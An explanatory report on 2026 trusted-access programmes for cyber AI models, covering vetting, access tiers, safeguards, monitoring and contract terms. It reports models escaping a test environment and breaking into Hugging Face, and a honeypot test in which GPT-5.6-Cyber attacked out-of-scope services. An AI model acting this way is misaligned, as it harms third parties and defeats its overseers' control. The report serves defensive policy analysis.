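# Government and company participation in trusted-access programmes for cyber AI

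## What trusted access to cyber AI is and how it began

In a trusted-access programme, an AI developer gives vetted users capabilities that it withholds from the public. In cybersecurity, those capabilities are mainly finding weaknesses in software and proving that an attacker could use them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, opened a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed in April, and by the end of July Google and Microsoft were each restricting access to a cyber model of their own. Participants include banks, browser makers, government agencies and, at the lower levels of access, individual researchers.

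### Flaws, exploits and patches

Every large program contains mistakes, and most of them do little harm. A vulnerability is a mistake that an outsider could use against the program's users. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to anyone who could fix it, so called because defenders have had zero days to prepare. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability to control or damage a system. A patch is corrected code, and it protects a machine only once someone has installed it.

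A case from August 2026 involves all of these. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a flaw that one of the company's models found in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. V8 gains speed by leaving out checks that it has calculated to be unnecessary. It wrongly left out one check while converting a value to a whole number, so an undefined value came out as an unexpectedly large number. A web page could use that number to look up an item in a list, and the browser would reach past the end of the list into memory that belonged to something else. An attacker could read or overwrite that memory and, with a second flaw that the same model found, break out of the enclosure that V8 builds around its own data. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the findings and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. Specialists use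 the term coordinated disclosure for reporting a flaw privately so that the software's maintainer can fix it before the details become public.

In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had discovered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) reported finding the repair in the system's public records. It was a single added check, dated March 2026, and most of the surrounding code was 25 to 27 years old.

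Attackers and defenders do the same work on a software flaw until the last step. Both read the code, look for the mistake and want a working exploit. The attacker uses the exploit to break in. The defender wants it because it is the surest proof that the flaw is real and serious, and then reports or patches the flaw. Security work of this kind is therefore dual-use, and a tool that makes it easier helps both sides.

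AI models have made it much easier to exploit software flaws. Willison quotes an Anthropic test on flaws in the Firefox browser that had already been patched. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, turned the flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and partly succeeded in 29 more attempts. These are Anthropic's own figures, but people with no AI product to sell noticed a change at about the same time. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the Linux kernel (the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers), said that AI-written security reports had gone from obviously wrong to good and real about a month earlier.

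### Why the words of a request are not enough

Developers limit how much of this their public models will do for anyone who asks, mainly through two safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they use a separate automatic filter, called a classifier, that monitors for signs of suspicious activity and can block it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes both.

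The wording of the worst requests is often enough to show that they are harmful. As of July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* classed requests such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk as "prohibited use", which has little or no defensive purpose. Its other category, "high-risk dual use", is harder to handle because it includes work that defenders need to do, such as exploiting flaws and building offensive tools. Anthropic acknowledged that need but blocked these requests by default as well.

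OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) gives an example in which a user asks the model to write and document an exploit for a publicly known flaw in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. A company that has just installed the patch has good reason to ask, because it can attack a test copy of its own server to check whether the patch works. Someone planning to attack companies that haven't installed the patch would make the same request. For an ordinary user, GPT‑5.5 either triggered an automatic block or declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. For a vetted user, the same model wrote the exploit, built a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on and ran the test.

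In the second request, the user named a website and asked the model to run the exploit against it, using a harmless command that reports a computer's operating system. This time even the vetted user's GPT-5.5 declined. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version that OpenAI reserved for specialised work, wrote a program to attack the live site, tested it on the vulnerable test server, broke in and got the command's output from that machine. Nothing in the request shows who owns the website. Adding "this is my own server" wouldn't help much, because an attacker could type that too. OpenAI had made the same point in February with the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", whose legitimacy depends on whether the code really belongs to the user.

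A filter that checks only the wording of a request blocks defenders if the developer sets it strictly and helps attackers if it is set loosely. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

Under trusted access, a developer also considers who is making a request. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026) argues that risk depends not only on the model but also on the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy and the level of access. A developer checks a participant once, through identity documents or company records, and then answers requests that it would refuse from a stranger. This reduces the problem but does not remove it. A thief can take over an honest tester's account, and an approved tester can turn dishonest, so developers keep monitoring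 participants and forbid some acts, such as extortion, for everyone.

### Withheld models and loosened safeguards

Two rather different things go by the name of trusted access, and they protect the public in different ways.

Anthropic withheld an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. When it announced the model on 7 April 2026, it said it had no plans for general release. Only participants in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that build or maintain critical software, could send the model requests, so outsiders could not try to trick a filter.

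OpenAI opened a level of access called Daybreak Blue on 10 August 2026. Participants use GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general-purpose model, without the filters that screen other customers' cyber requests. The model keeps its trained refusals, however, and these still block many requests. Blue made almost no difference when OpenAI tested requests for advanced techniques, such as getting round a login or gaining administrator rights. Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue access. Blue is more useful for routine defensive work, such as analysing malicious software or responding to a break-in, which the filters can also block.

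GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for the higher level, Daybreak Red, completed 95.0% of the same requests. OpenAI withholds this model from general release too, but it differs largely in that it refuses fewer requests. In May, the company said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6-Cyber did have extra training in finding zero-days and building exploits, and it beat Sol on some tests. Sol did better on others, including one in which a model must develop a V8 flaw into a full exploit within 300 steps.

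The distinction matters most when a safeguard fails. Anyone who finds wording that gets past a public model's filters and trained refusals can use that model's skills. A withheld model is safe from this, at least until someone steals a participant's account or a rival developer releases an equally strong model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, explains that the company was withholding its model because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough for the general release of a model with Mythos-level cyber skills. Anthropic had meanwhile been testing new safeguards on a weaker model. Suzu Labs' *The Wall Around Claude 4.7 Does Not Extend to Dread* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April with deliberately reduced cyber abilities, automatic filters and a first Cyber Verification Program,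 through which security professionals could apply to have some of the blocks lifted.

On 9 June, a week after the statement about missing safeguards, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes it as a Mythos-class model for general use. With that release Anthropic, too, began to rely on filters.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-6 Cyber

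Developers were releasing models to some people before others well before 2026. In 2019 OpenAI published GPT-2, a text-writing model, in stages and shared it with selected partners. The worry then was disinformation, and OpenAI said it wanted to give people time to assess the model and discuss its effects on society. RUSI sees the 2026 programmes as consolidating that practice. This seems right about phased release, but the 2019 stages mainly delayed access for everyone, whereas a trusted-access programme selects who gets access.

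OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, which it then considered its most capable model for cyber work. Individuals had to pass an identity check, and a few organisations could use more permissive models by invitation. Project Glasswing followed two months later and was much narrower, starting with roughly 50 organisations. OpenAI responded on 14 April with GPT-5.4-Cyber, more access levels and a plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

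The gap between the two companies' approaches was near its widest in May. OpenAI launched Daybreak, a broader security initiative that included Trusted Access for Cyber. MacRumors (2026), reporting the launch on 11 May, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as wanting to work with "as many companies as possible". CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described Daybreak as more open than Anthropic's approach but still carefully gated. Anthropic widened access on 2 June by extending Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The same day, the White House issued an executive order on early government access to the most capable models.

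Other developers joined over the summer. On 21 July Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model that finds flaws and writes patches. According to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026), Google at first reserved it for governments and trusted partners. Six days later, *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) presented Microsoft's first cyber model. Customers can reach it only through MDASH, Microsoft's system for finding and repairing flaws, and access, according to Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash*, is limited to "verified defenders". On 2 September Google formalised its arrangement as the Fairwind Program. According to Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, the programme already had more than 650 participants, who were using a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber.

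OpenAI had meanwhile reorganised Daybreak into its Blue and Red levels on 10 August, days after saying it would delay its upcoming model Astra because safety tests had shown critical hacking abilities. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team dated 25 August, reports that Anthropic also gave defenders wider access to Mythos 5's cyber skills and expanded its Cyber Verification Program.

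The largest change on Anthropic's side came on 6 October, when the company rebuilt that programme with three tiers of access, each with its own permitted work, entry requirements and limits. The tiers are Defense Access, Red Team Access (a red team attacks its own organisation's systems, or a client's, with permission, to find the weak points) and Specialized Access, into which Anthropic is moving the members of Glasswing. Every tier includes Mythos models, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). In April only some 50 organisations could use a model of that class, but since October an independent researcher with a paid subscription has been able to apply for one, with safeguards that Anthropic adjusts to the tier. Anthropic has largely merged the two kinds of gating, and now grants the restricted model and the looser safeguards through a single application.

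OpenAI announced its newest restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), it outperformed GPT-6 Astra, the general model from which OpenAI made it, on most cyber tasks, even counting only tasks that Astra did not refuse. The access limits therefore cover a more capable model, not just one that refuses less. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 high-severity zero-days in Firefox and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. OpenAI rates the model Critical for cybersecurity on its own scale of dangerous capabilities, one level above the High rating it gave GPT-5.6-Cyber in August. OpenAI first gave access to selected Daybreak Red customers and plans to extend it to the rest.

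## How participants are vetted and what each tier permits

Organisations apply to either programme for a particular tier, and the checks become stricter as the permitted work comes closer to a real attack. Anthropic publishes a list of the proof it accepts for each tier. OpenAI publishes which models each tier unlocks but tells applicants much less about how it selects them.

### Anthropic's three tiers

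The rules Anthropic published on 6 October 2026 cover security work that its ordinary safeguards block. Programmers don't need to apply to have a model review code, patch a known flaw or sort security alerts.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Limit on users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Monitoring systems, responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, writing rules that detect attacks, confirming and ranking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
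| Red Team Access | Penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission), imitating known attackers, building offensive tools, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though high demand is causing delays |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

All three tiers include the same models, starting with Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. A higher tier therefore gives a participant looser cyber safeguards, not a stronger model. Anthropic's other safeguards, such as its limits on biology research, stay in place for everyone.

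Specialized Access is meant for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks banks use to transfer money to one another. Applicants must show that they have authority to test such systems and must list the activities they can't carry out under Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application "in collaboration with the US government". Operating critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify, and Anthropic steers most operators to Defense Access.

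Anthropic bans some activities in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. A team with Specialized Access may look for a way into a power company's control system, but it may not shut off a substation to show the danger. Anthropic also warns that its models will sometimes refuse work that a participant's tier allows, because the company is still adjusting its filters.

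### OpenAI's two tiers

In August 2026 the difference between OpenAI's two tiers was fairly simple: Daybreak Blue loosened the safeguards on the general-purpose model, and Daybreak Red added models trained for cyber work. Newer models have complicated it. This was the position in late November, according to OpenAI's overview of the programme, which uses "reduced refusals" for the looser treatment:

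| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
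| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

By late November, Blue participants had to choose between the newest models with standard safeguards and older ones, such as GPT-6 Sol, with fewer refusals. OpenAI says it is working to reduce refusals on Astra for Blue participants. Anthropic's Defense Access already includes Mythos 5.2, though with tighter safeguards than the two tiers above it.

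Every Red organisation can use GPT-5.6-Cyber, but only those with a separate approval can use its successor, GPT-6 Cyber. The extra approval may protect less than it appears to, because Red organisations already get reduced refusals on Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the AI security lab Irregular found Astra and GPT-6 Cyber broadly comparable, except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber did better. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges.

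### What the completion-rate test measures

OpenAI's internal test of the gap between Blue and Red, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, measures how often a model complies with risky requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. OpenAI reported that Sol completed 1.5% of the requests without Blue and 2.0% with it, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier restricted model, completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

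One request that OpenAI printed beside these results was for a complete Mac program that bypasses the prompts protecting the computer's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by Chrome. Cookies keep people logged in to websites, so a thief could use the program to take over accounts. A red team could use it to show a client what an intruder would gain from one infected laptop. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered the request, while GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did Sol both with and without Blue.

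The test measures a model's willingness to comply, so a request may count as completed even if the exploit doesn't work. OpenAI measures ability with other tests, including ExploitGym, in which a model has to turn known flaws into working exploits.

The figures for Sol are also poor evidence about Blue. Removing the filters raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, so almost all of the refusals must have come from training. That is unsurprising, because OpenAI chose requests from the most dangerous end of security work. OpenAI's announcement gives no completion rate for the quite different requests of an analyst who wants to know what a suspicious attachment does or whether a patch has closed a hole.

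An incident in July suggests that ordinary safeguards were an obstacle to responding to break-ins, which the completion-rate test leaves out. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a large online library of AI models and code. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio as saying that Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use frontier models during the incident and that Blue fixes this problem.

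### From application to working access

An organisation makes one application. Anthropic accepts it only from the account's owner or administrator. At OpenAI, any employee can start the application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. OpenAI has separate forms for individuals, companies and governments.

Both companies then check who is applying. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical identity document, such as a passport, and may ask for a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a similar check on companies. The verification service Persona carries it out by email, and OpenAI then makes its own assessment. Individual applicants must be at least 18, and OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. If an individual fails the check, OpenAI's support staff can't overrule the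 result or explain the checks behind it.

The next question is whether the applicant really does security work. For Defense Access, Anthropic asks only for a description of that work. For Red Team Access it wants evidence, which depends on the kind of applicant:

- **A testing firm** needs one proof in its own name. It can be a recent credit for a flaw in the CVE list (the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities), authority to issue CVE numbers, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident-response teams) or a testing accreditation such as CREST.
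- **A smaller firm without any of these** must have been registered for at least a year, describe its services publicly and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates. It also supplies a client reference, a test report or a statement of work from the past 12 months.
- **A company's own red team** must prove that the company has a security programme, for instance with an ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) that has run for a year. It names its team and lead, confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and shows its skill through certificates, public work or an internal test report.
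- **A government red team** supplies the same information about its people and tests, but doesn't have to prove that it has a security programme.

Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check at the source, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. OpenAI publishes no comparable list of evidence. It may ask about an organisation's cyber skills and planned work, and it weighs identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last factor gives OpenAI a lot of discretion. A purchase or contract alone doesn't guarantee access.

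Applicants must also protect their own accounts against takeover, and Anthropic's requirements rise with the tier. As of October, an organisation with Defense Access must use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and replace its API keys, the secret strings that let programs use the model, at least every seven days. A stolen key works until somebody cancels it. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys in this tier, and the second proof must be one that a fake login page can't capture. Red Team Access already requires that stronger login, along with company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network connections and background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds a single company login for all services, and malware protection on managed devices.

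OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. Organisations must enforce a single company login wherever they use Red, and by default, programs can reach GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses that OpenAI has approved.

Approval often takes effect only after an administrator acts. On Anthropic's business platforms, administrators assign the tier to chosen groups or workspaces. In the two higher tiers, they may add only members of the team named in the application. For those tiers in the Claude Console, every administrator also takes up one of the 75 or 25 places, and an organisation that exceeds the limit loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off until an administrator enables it for particular users or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding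 tool, users who sign in through ChatGPT must also switch Daybreak on before making a request. OpenAI suggests checking the setup by running the React Server Components exploit on a local machine, but warns that the model may still refuse.

### What the checks establish and how monitoring fills the gap

These checks are reasonably good at establishing who an applicant is and whether it has done legitimate security work, but weaker at assessing the applicant's own security. Anthropic's software can enforce some rules, such as the expiry of API keys. For others, such as background checks on staff, the published process relies on the organisation's word.

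Vetting cannot establish what an approved person will do later, and a reputable firm can still hire someone who misuses its access. Anthropic asks a company's red team to confirm that it tests only with permission, but a developer cannot check in advance that this will be true of every future test. OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, says its measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

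By late November, OpenAI had found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked some of their holders to reapply.

Vetting also doesn't cover the model's behaviour, and a model can attack the wrong system while working for an honest tester. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test for this called ExploitGym Honeypot. A model gets a difficult assignment surrounded by other services that are easy to break into, and attacking any of them counts as a violation. Riley reports that, without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber committed violations in 5.51% of graded runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With the instructions, OpenAI saw no violations by GPT-6 Cyber. GPT-5.6-Cyber's rate is high for a tool used on real networks, and every Red organisation has been able to use that model since November.

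Developers therefore keep monitoring participants after approving them. Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data to look for misuse, although organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without retention. By default, it also requires human review of warnings from its automated systems. Amazon's Bedrock, a service through which companies rent AI models, doesn't yet support that review, so only organisations with an exemption can use the programme there.

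OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. For GPT-6 Cyber, the company added extra monitoring for rule-breaking by the model and more frequent check-ins when a request involves high-risk behaviour, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*.

Some participants object to developers using their session data. In late October OpenAI told people with personal Blue accounts that it would use their sessions "to improve our models", even if they had chosen not to share data. Some feared that they would be training a competitor. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that they could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. The dispute complicates vetting because a security researcher's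 sessions can contain unpublished flaws, but the developer can't spot misuse without some access to the contents.

Both companies can take access away. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw it at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Individuals approved by OpenAI can also lose their approval by, for example, removing the only physical security key from their account. They then have to repeat the identity check and may not be approved again.

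### A hospital and a testing firm

Suppose a regional hospital has six security staff and no red team. Once a year it hires a five-person penetration-testing firm that has been in business for two years.

The hospital should qualify for Anthropic's Defense Access. An administrator applies, passes the business check and attests to the login and key rules. The team can then ask a Mythos model to reverse-engineer ransomware found on a ward computer, or to confirm that a flaw reported in the patient portal is real. If the hospital has a Team plan, Anthropic turns on access for every user, including people who do no security work. With an Enterprise plan, the administrator can choose which users get access.

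The hospital can't get access to test how far an intruder could move from that ward computer towards the patient records. This is penetration testing, which requires Red Team Access, and the hospital has no testing team to name. Anthropic advises organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply. Specialized Access is harder still for the hospital to get, although people's lives depend on its systems.

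Hospitals have a second route, which doesn't involve using the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model and can try to steer it towards harm, so Anthropic is working with security companies to run Mythos in the background of their products. The hospital would receive a suggested patch or an alert, but couldn't ask the model for an exploit. For a team of six, this may be more useful than a model that somebody has to find time to operate.

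At OpenAI the hospital would start with Daybreak Blue, where it could use GPT-6 Sol, with fewer refusals, to analyse the ransomware and check its patches. A request to break through the portal's login would probably still fail, judging by the completion rates for the earlier Sol, and the hospital would need Red approval to go further. Riley reports that OpenAI is creating a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure, which might suit a hospital with its own testers. Cost is a smaller obstacle than it was, since OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months. Critical-infrastructure operators and nonprofits are among those who can register for it.

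The testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access. One recent CVE credit in the firm's name would meet the evidence requirement. Without one, it could rely on its two years of registration, its public description of its services, two certified testers and a redacted report from a recent job. It would also need an Enterprise or API account and background checks on its staff. If it qualified for Defense Access, it would have that tier while it waited for Red Team Access. A tester working alone who applied as an individual could get Defense Access at most, however good their record.

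Even Red Team Access wouldn't let the firm start work on the hospital's network, because the tier covers only the firm's own systems and independent research. Client work needs a second approval, under which the firm's staff operate the model and give the hospital only results they have reviewed. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week.

OpenAI stops the firm at the same point. As an organisation, the firm can apply for Daybreak Red and, if approved, use GPT-5.6-Cyber on its own systems. OpenAI also allows Daybreak on someone else's systems with the owner's explicit permission, which the hospital would give. But ordinary approval excludes "externally offered security services", such as a paid test of the hospital's network. The firm would have to apply to OpenAI's separate partner programme before it could use the model on the job.

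## How trusted access differs from ordinary software distribution

The testing firm would face none of these obstacles with ordinary attack tools. Once the hospital agreed to a test, the firm could download an exploit toolkit and start work the same day, without asking the toolkit's makers for anything. Under trusted access, the developer decides whether the firm may start and can also stop it partway through.

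### A scanner, a toolkit and a hosted model

A vulnerability scanner such as Tenable's Nessus checks an organisation's machines for known flaws and reports the ones that need attention. An exploit toolkit such as the Metasploit Framework also supplies ready-made exploits for known flaws and code for controlling a machine after a break-in. Tenable sells Nessus, while the security company Rapid7 and outside volunteers develop Metasploit in public and give it away. Terms vary by product, so the table shows the usual terms for each kind of tool alongside OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules as of autumn 2026.

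| | Commercial scanner | Open-source exploit toolkit | Trusted-access programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may obtain it | Almost any paying customer outside sanctioned countries | Anyone with an internet connection | Applicants whom the developer approves |
| Proof of purpose | Usually none beyond accepting the licence | None | Identity check and a description of security work, with more evidence for higher tiers |
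| What the user holds | An installed copy and a subscription to updates | A copy of the source code, to keep and change | Permission to send requests to a model on someone else's computers |
| Monitoring of use | Mostly licence and account data | None | Automatic screening of requests and, by default, retention of them |
| Resale | Usually forbidden, though many licences allow paid work for clients | Allowed | Forbidden; services for clients need separate approval |
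| Withdrawal | Updates stop when payment stops | Impossible | A change to the account |
| Liability | Usually capped for both sides | Authors accept none | OpenAI removes the cap on what the participant may owe, but keeps its own |
| Recourse after refusal | Buy a rival product | Nobody can refuse | Reapply; neither company publishes a route to an outside appeal |

Most of these differences follow from whether the user receives a copy. Rapid7 could not recall Metasploit, because anyone who has the code can keep it and pass it on. A participant in a trusted-access programme never receives the model. Instead, the developer's systems store a setting for the participant's account that changes which requests the model will answer.

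Anthropic has measured how much a model's safeguards affect the cyber tasks it completes. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the company tested Claude Opus 5.5 on ten multi-stage cyber challenges, running each one five times under each of three sets of safeguards. With ordinary safeguards, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the Defense Access safeguards, they blocked 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. With the Red Team Access safeguards, they blocked none, and the model completed 34. Access levels can also be changed quickly. OpenAI tells administrators to allow about 15 minutes for a new level to take effect in its API.

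The developer keeps the model and can also retire it, whereas a ten-year-old copy of Metasploit still runs. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027 and tells customers to move to a newer model. A team that has built its testing routine around the old model will have to check that routine again.

Scanner companies rarely ask customers why they want the product, partly because a scanner reports flaws without exploiting them. Exploit toolkits do exploit flaws, but the security profession has largely accepted their free distribution because attackers have similar tools anyway and defenders need to test against them. Free distribution is harder to accept for a model that can find zero-days and write new exploits on request than for a collection of exploits for known flaws, most of which already have patches. This is the best reason for treating models and toolkits differently.

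Developers also see far more of what their customers do. Metasploit works the same way whether or not its user has permission to attack the target. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI has added checks on whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Customers who don't want a developer to keep records of their use have some alternatives. OpenAI generally requires projects that retain no data to use a separate arrangement called Private Safety Processing. Anthropic is preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let eligible companies store the data in cloud systems they control while checks for misuse continue.

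Both companies allow some commercial use. Besides client work like the testing firm's, OpenAI lets approved partners build selected capabilities into a product that gives customers a limited kind of result. Anthropic reviews each service or product separately and doesn't yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model themselves. It may remove participants who serve customers without approval. By contrast, a consultant whose scanner licence covers client work doesn't need the manufacturer's approval for each new service.

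A customer rejected by one scanner company can buy a similar product from another. But few companies offer a model comparable to Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber, and each sets its own entry rules. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and keep any lower tier they qualified for. A company that already pays OpenAI can take a dispute to arbitration, but it would struggle to show that a refusal broke the contract, because OpenAI never promised it access.

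### What OpenAI's participants sign

OpenAI sets out participants' duties in an addendum to its ordinary business contract. The terms described here are those of August 2026, when the programme was still called Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI has since renamed the application form, but its late-November help pages keep the limits on purpose, sharing and resale.

Under the August addendum, OpenAI grants access only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes", and only to the customer's own staff. The addendum forbids "Cyber Abuse", defined by a list of techniques that includes stealing credentials, evading detection and moving from machine to machine inside a network. Red teams routinely use these techniques, so OpenAI adds an exception for authorised security testing, as long as the work doesn't enable real harm or target live systems without permission. By November its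 help page had a simpler definition, under which dual-use work becomes abuse if the user has malicious intent, lacks authorisation or goes beyond it. Testers can apply this definition more easily because it depends on permission and intent rather than on the technique used.

The customer also guarantees that everything in its application is true and must tell OpenAI in writing when the information changes. Failing to do so is a material breach, meaning one serious enough to justify ending a contract. Read literally, the notice requirement covers even a change of named contact.

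Several clauses that look severe are routine. The next table compares the addendum with the May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard business contract.

| Subject | Standard contract, May 2025 | Addendum, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Resale | No resale of accounts or sale of API keys, but customers may build the model into their own products | No sharing or selling of access or its capabilities without written consent |
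| Activity on the account | Customer answers for all of it | Customer answers for everything done with approved credentials |
| Refunds | None, except where the law or the contract provides for one | None if OpenAI suspends or ends access |
| Grounds for suspension | A legal requirement, a breach by the customer, or a "Security Emergency" | Whatever OpenAI deems necessary, in its sole discretion |
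| Claims by outsiders | Customer covers the cost of lawsuits over misuse, without a cap | Customer covers the cost of misuse of its credentials, without a cap |
| Other breaches by the customer | Liability normally capped at 12 months' fees | No cap |

Responsibility for credentials is an ordinary term, and the lack of refunds more or less is too. The indemnity (a promise to cover someone else's losses) is uncapped, as indemnities already are in the standard contract. The change is that OpenAI also removes the cap on the customer's other liabilities under the addendum.

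Suppose a company pays OpenAI $300,000 a year, and one of its employees lends an approved login to a friend, who breaks into a retailer's network. If the retailer sues OpenAI, the company must cover all of OpenAI's costs under both the standard contract and the addendum. If OpenAI also spends $2 million investigating the break-in and tries to recover that money from the company, the standard contract would normally limit what the company owes to $300,000, unless it had been grossly negligent or had acted deliberately. The addendum removes that limit but keeps the cap on OpenAI's own liability to the company. Government bodies don't have to indemnify OpenAI if the law bars them from doing so.

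The suspension clause is the larger change in practice. In the standard contract, OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to warn the customer, keep a suspension narrow and restore service once the customer has fixed the problem. It must also give the customer 30 days to fix a breach before ending the contract. The addendum contains no such promises about trusted access. The standard contract already gives OpenAI broad grounds for suspension, since a "Security Emergency" includes any use that could reasonably expose it to liability, but the customer can at least ask which ground applies and what it must do to regain access. Under the addendum, OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, even if it is only uneasy. Anthropic also reserves sole discretion, but ties it to activity that violates its policies.

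OpenAI reasonably wants this freedom, because a developer that suspects someone is using a stolen account shouldn't have to wait 30 days to act. But the same freedom can harm honest participants. A hospital that loses its scanner subscription during a ransomware attack still has the installed program and last week's results, whereas one that loses access to a model can't continue its analysis.

### Cobalt Strike and the problem of copies

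The practice of selling attack tools only to vetted customers predates cyber AI. Cobalt Strike, now sold by the security company Fortra, lets a red team imitate an intruder in a client's network. The team plants a small program on one machine, controls it from a server, and tries to reach more valuable systems while the client's defenders try to detect the intrusion. Microsoft credited Fortra with "stringent customer vetting practices" in *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023).

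Despite the vetting, criminals stole older versions of the tool and altered them to run without a valid licence. Microsoft links one of these "cracked" copies to the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, in which the attackers took over more than 80% of the IT system and forced an organisation of over 100,000 people offline. Microsoft also reported that hackers had used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years.

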